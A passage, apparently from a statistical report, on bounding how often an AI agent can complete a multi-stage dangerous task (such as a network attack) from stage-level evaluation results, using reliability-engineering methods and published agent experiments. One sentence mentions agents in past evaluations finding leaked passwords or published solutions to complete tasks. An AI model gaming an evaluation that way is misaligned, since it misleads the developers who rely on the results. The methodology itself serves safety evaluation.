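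Unlike a cap on lift, these formulas raise smaller probabilities by a larger factor. Low dependence raises a rate of 0.1 by less than half but multiplies a rate of 0.001 by about fifty. This fits the idea that a shared cause can make a rare event likely. Easterling suggested a compromise in which the earlier outcome multiplies the odds of the next event. No multiplier on the odds can push a probability above 1. Tripling the odds turns a rate of 0.1 into 0.25, which gives 0.0016 for EQUAL.

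Swain and Guttmann chose the weights because the results looked believable. They first tried a logarithmic scale but rejected it because low dependence between two tasks with error rates of 0.003 gave a joint probability of about 0.00004, which they considered unrealistically small. They also considered the jump from zero to low dependence too large on a scale with steps of a quarter. They presented the values they chose as interim and advised analysts to use data where they had it. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts still use the same formulas.

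Yang and Park show how to estimate the weight from counts of joint failures. In a demonstration, student operators worked through a reactor startup on a simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weights run from 20% to 100%, all above the 14% that THERP uses for moderate dependence. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. The estimates also assume that, without dependence, an action fails once in 1,000 times, far less often than the students failed. In one pair, the second action failed in 53% of the trials in which the first had failed, and the estimated weight was 53%. But the second action failed in a third of all trials, and if that were its rate without dependence, the weight would be only 30%.

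*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) points out that the formulas can also break the laws of probability. In its example, the first event has probability 0.7 and the second has probability 0.04. The second event's probability given the first is highest when the second happens only together with the first, and even then it is $0.04/0.7$, or about 0.057. THERP gives 0.088 at the low dependence level. For UNEVEN, high dependence at every step gives an end-to-end rate of 0.25, five times the weakest-link bound. Anyone who applies the formulas to stages with different rates therefore has to cap the result at the lowest rate.

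THERP also simplifies by modeling each task's dependence only on the task immediately before it. In the example with 1% of aligned runs, the conditional rate rises from 0.109 at the second stage to 0.55 at the fourth, so an analyst who assigned every stage the same dependence level would be wrong about at least one.

Choosing the level of dependence is the hardest part. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to consider how close the tasks are in time, place and function, and to choose the higher level when in doubt. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice adds whether the same people do the tasks, whether they rely on the same cues, and whether one decision affects how they interpret the next. If nearly all of these links are present, analysts should generally assume very high or complete dependence. In an AI agent's run, the same model works through every stage in one session and reads its own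 earlier conclusions. The stages may call for different skills, but by nuclear standards a developer would still need a good reason to assume low dependence or less.

For low to moderate dependence, the guide also gives rough multipliers of 3 to 10, which are applied to the independent probability of the next failure. Applied to EQUAL, a factor of 3 gives 0.0027 and a factor of 10 gives 0.1, the same result as making no assumption about dependence. Most human errors in these analyses have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the multipliers are more informative near the bottom of that range. More recently, Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021) described a method in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

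### Floors under multiplied probabilities

Analysts also set a floor on the product of the probabilities. The NRC's 2005 guide suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not be below about 0.00001 unless the analyst can justify it. Its reason is that something outside the model, such as an operator's heart attack, could cause all the failures at once. The guide also warns against multiplying four probabilities of 0.1 to get 0.0001 without checking for dependence, and EQUAL uses the same numbers.

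The floor would not change the result for EQUAL, which is already ten times higher at 0.0001. For a task with ten stages at 0.1, it would raise the product from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100,000. That is still a weak safeguard, because in EQUAL one aligned run in 10,000 would be enough to add 0.00001, the value of the floor, to the end-to-end rate.

Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, found no consensus on how to use floors. Some later guidance relaxed the floor to 0.000001. Many analysts treated the floor as an absolute limit, though the NRC may have intended it only as a signal to check again for dependence. Presley and colleagues note, in favour of a floor, that it keeps important accident sequences from dropping out of the analysis and that existing methods leave out some causes of joint failure.

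One objection to probability floors is double counting. If two accident sequences each get a floor of 0.00001 because of the same possible heart attack, adding them counts the heart attack twice. A developer who added up floors for fifty dangerous tasks would make the same mistake if one flaw in the evaluation could affect them all. A floor also gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery as to one with five, so analysts can't tell which is safer.

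A floor can keep a developer from claiming too much, but it can't show that the true rate is that low. To support a particular value, an evaluator would need to know how often something the analysis leaves out lets a run complete the whole task. Records of past evaluations in which agents found leaked passwords or published solutions would provide some initial evidence.

### Stages that may be impossible for the model

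A different argument replaces the success rate at one stage with the probability that the model can pass it at all. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed it for safety systems in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is “Possibly Perfect”* (2012), which considers two channels that can each bring a plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail.

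The system fails only if both channels, A and B, fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't vary between emergencies, so it is independent of whether A fails in a given one. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even if the two channels' failures are not independent. If A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

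For an AI model, let $p_A$ be the success rate at stage A, and let $g$ be the probability that the model can do stage B at all. If it can't, it never completes the task. If it can, the worst case is that it passes B in every run in which it passes A. The joint probability is therefore at most

$$p_A \times g.$$

The argument doesn't help with EQUAL as it stands, because a model that passes every stage a tenth of the time is clearly capable of each one. Suppose instead that there is one stage of the four that the model has never passed, and the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that it can. If the model passes another stage at a rate of 0.1, the upper limit on its chance of completing the task is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

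The 0.001 figure is partly a degree of belief. The evaluator thinks there is a 99% chance that the model never completes the task and a 1% chance that it completes up to a tenth of runs, so this particular model could succeed in more than 0.1% of runs. Over many runs, however, the figure is more reassuring than an ordinary success rate of 0.001. A model with that rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent runs. Under the possibly-perfect argument, the chance that the model ever succeeds is at most 1%, however many times it runs.

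The multiplication still requires one kind of independence, which is that the evaluator's estimate of $p_A$ must be the same whether or not the model turns out to be able to do B. This holds automatically if the evaluator knows $p_A$ exactly. Otherwise, the evaluator's uncertainty about A may be linked to their uncertainty about B, because a model that can do B is probably better at A than the evaluator estimated.

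Suppose the evaluator thinks $p_A$ is 0.05 with probability 90% and 0.55 with probability 10%, which averages 0.1. If the model can do B only in the second case, the limit is $0.01 \times 0.55 = 0.0055$ instead of $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. If the evaluator knows only the average of 0.1 and the 1% chance that the model can do B, the weakest-link bound applies to these beliefs, and the limit is the smaller of the two, 0.01.

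Littlewood and Rushby handle linked doubts by assigning a probability to anything that would undermine both claims, and assuming that both channels fail in that case. For a model, the shared doubt might be that the evaluator's prompts failed to bring out its real ability at either stage. If the evaluator gives this a probability of 0.001 and assumes that the model would then be certain to complete the task, the upper limit on its chance of completion rises from 0.001 to about 0.002. This limit holds only if the remaining doubts are independent.

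Failed trials alone are poor evidence that a stage is impossible, since they can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. For software, a mathematical proof can support a claim of perfection. The closest equivalent for a model is a physical or logical obstacle, such as a missing network connection or a secret key that is too long to guess. An evaluator who can show only that a model without the ability would pass B at most once in 10,000 runs has to add 0.0001 to the limit.

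### Results for the EQUAL task

The last row of the table changes one stage of EQUAL, as described above. The THERP results are estimates, and the others are upper bounds or exact rates under the stated assumption.

| Assumption | End-to-end rate | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Stage rates only |
| Positive dependence | 0.1 | Nothing that helps at one stage hurts at another |
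| Passing earlier stages never helps at the next | 0.0001 | Later stages tested from states and budgets that real runs reach |
| Lift of at most 2 | 0.0008 | Stage rates stay below 0.2 under the best conditions |
| Lift of at most 3 | 0.0027 | Stage rates stay below 0.3 under the best conditions |
| 0.1% of runs aligned, the rest independent | 0.0002 | Thousands of runs that reveal their shared causes |
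| 1% of runs aligned, the rest independent | 0.0011 | Hundreds of runs that reveal their shared causes |
| Zero correlation between every pair of stages | 0.01 | Runs that attempt both stages of each pair |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 0.019 | Runs that attempt both stages of each pair |
| THERP, low dependence | 0.0003 | Expert judgement, or counts of joint successes |
| THERP, moderate dependence | 0.0012 | Expert judgement, or counts of joint successes |
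| THERP, high dependence | 0.017 | Expert judgement, or counts of joint successes |
| Independence with a floor of 0.00001 | 0.0001 | Evidence for independence, plus records of unexpected successes |
| 1% chance that the model can do one stage at all | 0.001 | A physical or logical obstacle, and no linked doubts about another stage |

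## Measured joint success on two or more stages

An evaluator can measure some of the dependence between stages instead of making assumptions about it. A run that starts at stage 2 and continues through stage 3 shows whether the model passes both. The share of such runs that pass both is a joint success rate, the probability that one run passes every stage in a named group of two or more.

A run that completes the task passes every group of stages, so the end-to-end rate can't exceed the smallest joint rate measured for any group. If 3% of runs pass both of the last two stages of the EQUAL task, at most 3% complete it, whatever the dependence between stages. The limit from the stage rates alone is 10%. The best group to test usually contains the hardest stages. In UNEVEN, the stage rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. If the stages in each tested pair were independent, testing the last stage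 with the third would lower the limit from 0.05 to 0.015, while testing it with the first would lower it only to 0.045.

Runs over several stages also depend less on prepared states, because the evaluator prepares only the state at the start of the group. The model then carries whatever it learns at one stage into the next.

Neighbouring stages are the easiest to test together. To measure stages 1 and 3 as a pair, the evaluator has to finish stage 2 for any run that fails it, so stage 3 again starts from a prepared state in those runs.

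### The full interval for three stages

With three stages and all three pair rates, we can work out everything the measurements imply. Here $p_{12}$ is the joint success rate at stages 1 and 2, $p_{13}$ and $p_{23}$ are defined the same way, and $x$ is the unknown end-to-end rate. Every run follows one of eight patterns of success and failure.

| Stages the run would pass | Share of runs |
|---|---|
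| All three | $x$ |
| Only 1 and 2 | $p_{12} - x$ |
| Only 1 and 3 | $p_{13} - x$ |
| Only 2 and 3 | $p_{23} - x$ |
| Only 1 | $p_1 - p_{12} - p_{13} + x$ |
| Only 2 | $p_2 - p_{12} - p_{23} + x$ |
| Only 3 | $p_3 - p_{13} - p_{23} + x$ |
| None | $1 - (p_1 + p_2 + p_3) + (p_{12} + p_{13} + p_{23}) - x$ |

No share can be negative. The rows that subtract $x$ therefore give upper limits on it, and the other rows give lower limits:

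$$x \le \min\bigl(p_{12},\; p_{13},\; p_{23},\; 1 - (p_1+p_2+p_3) + (p_{12}+p_{13}+p_{23})\bigr),$$

$$x \ge \max\bigl(0,\; p_{12}+p_{13}-p_1,\; p_{12}+p_{23}-p_2,\; p_{13}+p_{23}-p_3\bigr).$$

Any $x$ between these limits makes all eight shares non-negative, and the shares always add up to 1, so tightening the interval requires measuring something else.

Here are three examples in which all stages have the same rate and so do all pairs.

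| Stage rate | Pair rate | Limits from stage rates alone | Limits with pair rates | Independence product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.729 |

With stage rates of 0.6 and pair rates of 0.3, the upper limit is 0.1, less than half the independence product of 0.216. It comes from the row for runs that pass no stage, and it is below every pair rate. That row can set the limit only if the three stage rates add up to more than 1. Otherwise, its expression is at least as large as the three pair rates combined, so the smallest pair rate is the upper limit. This is the case for a model that is weak at every stage.

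The limit from that row also needs more care than the others because it subtracts the stage rates. If a prepared state is too easy, the measured stage rate is too high. That is harmless for the weakest-link bound but makes this limit too low. If the true stage rates in the second example were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the upper limit would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

### Independence in pairs and triples

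Even if every two stages are independent, multiplying all the stage rates isn't justified. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, trace one of the earliest counterexamples to the mathematician Bernstein. In a version of it, two fair coins decide a three-stage run. The run passes stage 1 if the first coin lands heads, stage 2 if the second does, and stage 3 if the coins match. Any two of these stages are independent, but the run passes all three whenever both coins land heads. This happens with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that multiplying the three stage rates gives.

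In EQUAL, if every two stages are independent, 1% of runs pass both stages in any given pair, so the end-to-end success rate is at most 1%. The rate reaches this limit in the pattern described earlier, where 1% of runs pass all four stages and 36% pass exactly one.

If every set of three stages is independent, each triple has a joint rate of 0.001, which becomes the new upper limit on the end-to-end rate. This limit can also be reached. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, one passes all four stages and none passes exactly three. Each of the six pairs has nine runs that pass only those two stages, each stage has 72 runs that pass it alone, and 657 runs pass no stage. Each stage then has $1 + 3 \times 9 + 72 = 100$ passes, each pair has 10 and each triple has 1, as independence requires. The end-to-end rate is still ten times the product of the four stage rates.

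Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*, give the general rule. Suppose that $k$ stages all have rate $p$ and that every group of $m$ stages is independent. The largest possible end-to-end rate is $p^m$ exactly when

$$p \le \frac{1}{k - m + 1}.$$

As long as this condition holds, adding stages doesn't lower the limit. If ten stages each have a 0.1 chance of success and every pair is independent, up to 1% of runs could complete the task, although the product of the ten probabilities is 1 in 10 billion. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need independence within every group of four stages, and there are 210 such groups. When the stages are easier than the condition allows, the limit falls below $p^m$. For four stages at 0.5 with independent pairs, the limit is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for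 a single pair and 1/16 for the product of all four probabilities.

When the stage rates differ, it helps to look only at the runs that pass the hardest stage. If that stage is independent of each of the others, these runs pass every other stage at its usual rate. We can then apply the Fréchet bounds to those runs alone. With the rates in increasing order, $p_1$ being the lowest,

$$p_1 \times \max\bigl(0,\; p_2 + \cdots + p_k - (k-2)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{end-to-end success}) \;\le\; p_1 \times p_2.$$

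For UNEVEN, the upper limit when every pair of stages is independent is $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$, and some pattern of runs reaches it. If every set of three stages is independent, the limit falls to $0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.009$, close to the product of all four rates, 0.0081. The remaining stage has a rate of 0.9, so its dependence on the other three can raise the chance of completing the task only slightly.

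Knowing that every pair of stages is independent leaves much more uncertainty about the chance of completing a longer task. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example of twelve pairwise independent events with probabilities ranging from 0.065 to 0.97. All twelve can happen together with probability 0.0064, or about 1 in 160, whereas full independence would make the probability about 1 in 370,000, the product of the twelve probabilities.

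Ramachandra and Natarajan also prove that the formula's lower limit is the best possible for any set of rates. The lower limit is useful for refuting a claim that a model can't complete the task. With stage rates of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the guaranteed end-to-end rate rises from 0.25 to 0.385 if every pair of stages is independent.

### A linear program for any set of measured rates

Measured joint success rates rarely equal the products of the single-stage rates exactly, and an evaluator may have joint rates for only some groups of stages. Hailperin's 1965 linear program handles every such case.

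1. List every pattern of passes and failures. A task with $k$ stages has $2^k$ patterns. Give each an unknown share of the runs, and require that the shares are not negative and add up to 1.
2. Write one equation for each measured rate. The shares of all patterns that pass every stage in the group must add up to the rate for that group.
3. Have a solver find the largest share that the all-pass pattern can take. This is the upper limit on the end-to-end rate, and the smallest share is the lower limit.
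4. Look at the shares the solver returns for the other patterns. They describe a population of runs that matches every measurement and still reaches the limit, and the evaluator can ask whether a real agent could behave like that.

If the solver finds no solution, the measured rates are inconsistent with one another. This can happen because of sampling error, or because the evaluator graded or set up a stage differently in different tests.

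The solver can also supply a short proof that the limit is right. It finds a score that is at least 0 for every run and at least 1 for a run that passes every stage, so the average score is at least the end-to-end rate. For three stages, one such score is 1, minus the number of stages passed, plus the number of pairs passed. Runs that pass zero, one, two and three stages score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average score is $1 - (p_1+p_2+p_3) + (p_{12}+p_{13}+p_{23})$, the fourth upper limit in the three-stage formula. Sibuya (1991), in *Bonferroni-Type Inequalities*, derives a family of bounds by looking for scores of this kind that depend only on how many of the events happen.

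This method is impractical for long tasks because the number of possible patterns of success and failure doubles with each added stage. Ten stages have 1,024 patterns, which a laptop can handle, but a 32-step network attack has about 4.3 billion. Boros notes that even checking whether a set of joint rates is consistent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large task.

One way to shrink the problem is to add up the joint rates of all groups of the same size and track only how many stages a run passes, a method Boros credits to Prékopa (1988). A 32-step attack then has 33 unknowns. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that this does not weaken the bound when all stages have the same rate and all pairs are independent. But it can weaken the bound a great deal when the rates differ, because counting passes discards the information that one stage is much harder than the rest. For UNEVEN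 with independent pairs, the smaller program gives an upper limit of 0.077, which is worse than the weakest-link bound of 0.05 and five times the 0.015 that the full program gives.

*Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, by Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, presents a more detailed program that uses the rates of single events and of pairs of events. It would have 14,913 unknowns for 32 stages. The program gives the exact answer for up to five events. In two randomly generated examples with eight and ten events, its lower limit on the chance that at least one event happens was within about 0.002 of the exact one. If each event is a failure at one stage, subtracting that limit from 1 gives an upper limit on end-to-end success.

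Hunter published a bound in 1976 that needs no solver, and Sibuya notes that Worsley rediscovered it in 1982. It is an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, so it improves the lower limit on end-to-end success. The evaluator adds up the stages' failure rates, chooses pairs that link all the stages without forming a loop, and subtracts each chosen pair's joint failure rate. A run that fails at three stages counts three times in the sum. It is subtracted at most twice, because a third chosen pair among those stages would close a loop, so it still counts at least once. The bound is tightest when the chosen pairs have the largest total joint failure rate. With stage success rates of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7 and independent pairs, the lower limit on end-to-end success is again 0.385.

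*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) takes a dynamic programming approach to these bounds and was partly inspired by an application in software reliability assessment.

### Adding sampling error

The program treats the joint rates as known. Bhardwaj and colleagues extend it to rates estimated from a limited number of runs. They compute an exact confidence interval for each measured rate and divide the allowed error equally among the intervals. With an allowed error of 5% and ten rates, each interval may miss its true rate 0.5% of the time. By the union bound, all ten intervals contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, even though they are computed from the same runs. They then solve for the largest and smallest end-to-end rates over every combination of true rates inside the intervals. The result assumes nothing about dependence between stages, but it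 requires the runs to be independent of one another.

Measuring more rates doesn't always improve the result, because each additional rate takes a share of the allowed error and so widens all the other intervals. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose listing in advance every rate that might enter the calculation and dividing the error among all of them. Adding a rate from the list can then tighten the result but never loosen it.

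One test of the method used four workers, all running the same AI model, which each attempted the same 717 retail and finance tasks. Ordinary code graded the attempts. Each worker stands in for a stage, and all four passed together on 53.3% of the tasks. The table shows the bounds on that rate implied by the results for smaller groups of workers.

| Rates used | Limits if the measured rates were exact | Limits with sampling error |
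|---|---|---|
| 4 single rates and 6 pair rates | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.246 to 0.609 |
| The same, plus 4 triple rates | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.412 to 0.596 |

Adding the triples raised the certified lower limit from 0.246 to 0.412 but lowered the upper limit only from 0.609 to 0.596. This is a large improvement for Bhardwaj and colleagues, who want to guarantee that a system works. It helps much less a developer arguing that a model is unable to do something, because that argument depends on the upper limit.

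With pairs alone, sampling error pushes the lower limit down by 0.26 and the upper limit up by only 0.05. The lower limit adds and subtracts several rates, as in $p_{12}+p_{13}-p_1$ for three stages, and the worst case puts each rate at the unfavourable end of its interval, so the errors add up. The upper limit can depend on a single joint rate, with the error from only one interval. Adding the triples removes more than half of the shift in the lower limit, but the upper limit has much less shift to remove.

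There was also little room to lower the upper limit, because the four workers mostly passed and failed together, and a group of three passed nearly as rarely as all four did. If stages are closer to independent, triples can lower the exact limit more, from 0.01 to 0.001 in EQUAL, but sampling error would then limit the gain. A triple with a true rate of 0.001 would most likely show at most one pass in 717 runs, and even zero passes would give a 97.5% upper limit of about 0.005.

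For an upper limit, an evaluator may do better to name one group in advance and ignore the rest. A pair that passed 55.7% of 717 runs would have a 97.5% upper limit of about 0.593 if the evaluator had named it beforehand. That is slightly lower than the 0.596 obtained from 14 rates and a linear program. If runs cover the whole task, the evaluator can count successes directly, as Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend. All four workers passed on 382 of the 717 tasks, which gives an upper limit of about 0.57.

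### Why a fitted model of dependence can fail

Statisticians often estimate the end-to-end rate from stage and pair rates by assuming a model of the dependence, commonly the one-factor Gaussian copula. This model gives each run a hidden quality drawn from a bell curve. The run passes a stage if a weighted sum of that quality and the stage's own random noise exceeds the stage's threshold. The thresholds determine the stage rates, and the weight on the hidden quality then determines the pair rates. With the thresholds and weight chosen to match the data, the model produces a single end-to-end rate instead of an interval.

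That single number depends on the bell curve as well as the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three components that each pass with probability 0.6, where any two both pass with probability 0.465. A Gaussian copula with these rates has an all-pass rate of 0.392. They also construct a distribution with the same single and pair rates whose all-pass rate is 0.330, the lowest that the three-stage formula allows. The highest all-pass rate it allows is 0.465, which equals the pair rate. The table gives the number of runs out of 1,000, rounded.

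| Components passed | Lowest possible | Gaussian copula | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 330 | 392 | 465 |
| Exactly two | 404 | 219 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 185 | 404 |
| None | 265 | 204 | 130 |

No amount of data on single components and pairs can tell these three populations apart.

Bhardwaj and colleagues drew samples from the population with the lowest all-pass rate, fitted the Gaussian copula, and computed a lower limit on that rate that should have been right 95% of the time. They did this 200 times at each sample size. The limit was right in 36% of the samples with 250 runs, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. When they sampled from a true Gaussian copula instead, it was right 94% to 96% of the time at every size. The linear program's lower limit was right in all 1,600 samples.

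More data made the fitted limit worse because it shrank the margin for sampling error without correcting the fitted model's estimate, which settles at 0.392 and is 0.062 too high. With few runs, the margin is wide enough to cover some of that gap, but as the number of runs grows, the limit approaches 0.392.

For an inability argument, the concern is the opposite case, in which the true population has the highest all-pass rate, 0.465. The fitted model still gives 0.392, so an upper limit based on it will be too low once the margin is smaller than 0.073, a larger gap than the one in the experiment. If the margin is about the same as for an ordinary measured rate, a nominal 95% upper limit would be right in only about a quarter of evaluations with 250 runs. With 2,000 runs, the limit would be around 0.41 and almost never right.

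The error can be proportionally much larger when success is rare. Suppose an evaluator tests every pair of stages in EQUAL and finds joint rates of 0.01. A Gaussian copula fitted to these rates has zero correlation between stages, which in that model makes all the stages independent, so it gives an end-to-end rate of 0.0001. The true rate could be 0.01, a hundred times higher, and more pair tests would only increase the evaluator's confidence in the wrong figure.

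Any model that turns single and pair rates into one end-to-end rate, Gaussian or not, picks a point inside the interval, and the choice has to be justified by something other than those rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues still report the fitted model's result, but only as a diagnostic. If it is far from the linear program's limit, measuring joint success on larger groups of stages might narrow the interval.

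### The cost of certifying a small joint rate

A group of stages requires the same minimum number of runs as the whole task. Certifying a joint success rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 97.5% confidence therefore again takes about 36,900 failed runs.

Testing a group of stages together raises the chance that every run fails. In EQUAL, forty trials of a single stage have only a 1.5% chance of all failing, while forty runs over two stages have a 67% chance if the stages are independent. Forty failures give an upper limit of 0.088 on the chance that a run succeeds, whether each run covers one stage or two.

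The advantage disappears as the target gets smaller. To claim that the model completes EQUAL at most once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator needs 3,688 runs of some group of stages with no passes. The evaluator has at least an even chance of getting them only if the group's true joint rate is about 1 in 5,300 or less. If the stages are independent, a pair passes once in 100 runs and a triple once in 1,000, so both pass too often. The whole task, at 1 in 10,000, would give a clean record 69% of the time, so the evaluator has to go back to testing full runs.

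Whether testing a smaller group of stages saves work also depends on where runs usually fail. If a run stops at its first failure, a full run of EQUAL attempts only about 1.1 stages on average, since nine in ten runs fail at the first stage. Starting at stage 3 and testing the last two stages together takes about as much work. In UNEVEN, where the early stages are easy, a full run attempts about 2.6 stages on average and a run over the last two attempts 1.3, assuming independence. If all stages take equally long, testing the pair takes half as much work per run. But runs pass the pair 1.5% of the time and the whole task only 0.8% of the time, so the lowest limit that testing the pair can support is nearly twice as high.

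## How strongly stage outcomes move together in AI agents

When researchers pool results over many tasks, AI agents tend to pass everything or fail everything, and the joint success rate comes close to the weakest-link bound. Within a single task, the measured dependence is weaker, and the joint success rate is closer to the independence product. Almost all of these results come from tasks that agents complete fairly often, but an inability argument concerns tasks they rarely complete.

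### Full runs compared with milestone estimates

Højmark and colleagues compared full runs with milestone estimates on ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four. They ran each task in full 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Product of milestone rates | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Full runs that passed every milestone in order | Full runs with the right final answer |
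|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

When a run had to pass every milestone in order, the observed rate fell inside the interval on nine of the ten tasks. In the exception, "agent script", the observed rate comes from a single successful run. If the true rate were 0.1%, a hundred runs would still contain at least one success about 10% of the time.

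This agreement doesn't show that the milestones are independent. The later milestone trials continued the model's own successful runs, so they measured conditional success rates, and multiplying those gives the right answer however the milestones depend on each other. The comparison could only have revealed dependence that isn't captured in the saved messages. Such dependence would have made full runs succeed more often than the product of the rates, and on nine tasks there was no clear sign of this. Højmark and colleagues did not test starting every trial from a human's solution, where dependence could distort the estimate most.

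When only the final answer counted, the observed success rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. As on the freon task, the extra successes came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone as graded, so dependence between stages can't explain them. On "food sales", the 95% success rate was again above even the weakest-link bound, which was at most 87.7%.

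### Two agents on the same mission

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured dependence more directly. In their main experiment, two AI agents worked on a retail or finance job, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The second agent received the first one's output, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always used Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second used the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each condition had 6,000 runs.

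If each agent counts as a stage, the published counts give these rates:

| Second agent's model | First agent passes | Second agent passes | Independence product | Both pass | Weakest-link bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 60.6% | 62.9% | 38.1% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| Smaller model, same company | 60.8% | 49.2% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 49.2% |
| Different company's model | 62.1% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% |

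With the same model in both places, the observed rate is 96% of the way from the product to the bound. With a model from a different company in one place, it is still 84% of the way. Using two different models weakened the association in every arrangement Bhardwaj and colleagues tried, but choosing them from different companies made no consistent further difference.

The handoff could explain some of the dependence, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder, but it can't be the main explanation. Agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output also failed together. When two copies of Mistral Small worked this way, both failed on about 84% of the missions that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% in the handoff.

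A smaller follow-up put Grok 4.5 in the first position, where it passed 98.3% of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed all 33 missions that Grok failed, plus 80 others. The joint success rate therefore equaled the weakest-link bound, 94.1%. Multiplying the two agents' pass rates gives 92.4%, so even the strongest possible dependence made little difference at such high pass rates.

### Easy and hard tasks pooled together

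The agents attempted each mission only once, so these counts can't show whether their results were linked within a mission or some missions were easier than others. Suppose 60% of missions are easy and 40% are hard. Each agent passes an easy mission with probability 0.995 and a hard one with probability 0.02, and the two agents' results on any given mission are independent. Each agent then passes 60.5% of missions, and both pass 59.4%. These figures almost match the same-model row of the table, even though the results are independent within each mission.

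For two stages, the gap between the joint rate and the product always splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{pass both}) - p_1 p_2 = \text{average covariance within a task} + \text{covariance of the stage rates across tasks}.$$

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.228.

For a claim about one fixed task, only dependence within that task matters, but for a claim about a class of tasks, dependence caused by differences between the tasks matters too. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten company networks, and its average success rate at each of four stages is 0.1, as in the EQUAL task. Every stage has a success rate of 0.05 on nine of the networks and 0.55 on the tenth. If the stages are independent on each network, the model completes the attack in about one in 160,000 runs on each of the nine harder networks and in 9% of runs on the tenth. On a network picked at random,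 it succeeds 0.92% of the time, about 92 times the product of the average rates.

The evaluator can avoid this error by multiplying the rates for each network separately and then averaging the products, as in Easterling's method for good, fair and poor conditions. But the average is the wrong figure if attackers can choose their target, because they will choose the tenth network.

Real tasks differ enough in difficulty to create substantial dependence between outcomes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, succeeded in 34.4% of runs. If every repair had been equally hard, five separate runs on the same repair would all have succeeded about 0.5% of the time. They actually did so 15.5% of the time, about 32 times as often. For a stronger agent built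 on Devstral 2, which succeeded in 63.5% of runs, all five succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with about 10% if every repair had been equally hard. Separate runs have little in common except the task, so nearly all of this dependence must come from some repairs being easier than others.

More runs on the same tasks won't settle a claim about a class of tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the noise between runs of one task from the differences between tasks, and more runs reduce only the noise. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. With 20 tasks drawn at random from this population, the estimated average success rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, even after unlimited runs on each task.

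### Dependence within one task

Researchers can separate the two kinds of dependence by repeating the same task. Lin and colleagues did this with ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games about four times each, taking up to 50 steps per attempt. A planning program that comes with ALFWorld calculated the distance to the goal after every step. The main analysis counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance.

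Lin and colleagues then calculated the correlation between getting a step right and getting every earlier step right. It was 0.079 when all games were pooled and 0.035 within the same game. A drop like this is expected if some games are harder than others.

The correlation within a game depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. It rose to 0.18 when any action the game allowed counted as correct, and was 0.40 when each step had to bring the agent closer to the goal. A second agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of 0.27 under both of these definitions and no clear correlation under the main one.

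Even weak dependence adds up over many steps. For the Qwen agent, multiplying the step success rates gives a 49% chance of getting the first 20 steps right, but the observed rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the product is 14% and the observed rate was 27%. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between games, since the figures appear to pool results across games.

The observed rate was much further from the weakest-link bound than from the product of the step success rates. The typical step succeeded about 96% of the time. If no step was much harder than that, the observed rate was a little over a quarter of the way from the product to the bound at 20 steps, and about a sixth of the way at 50.

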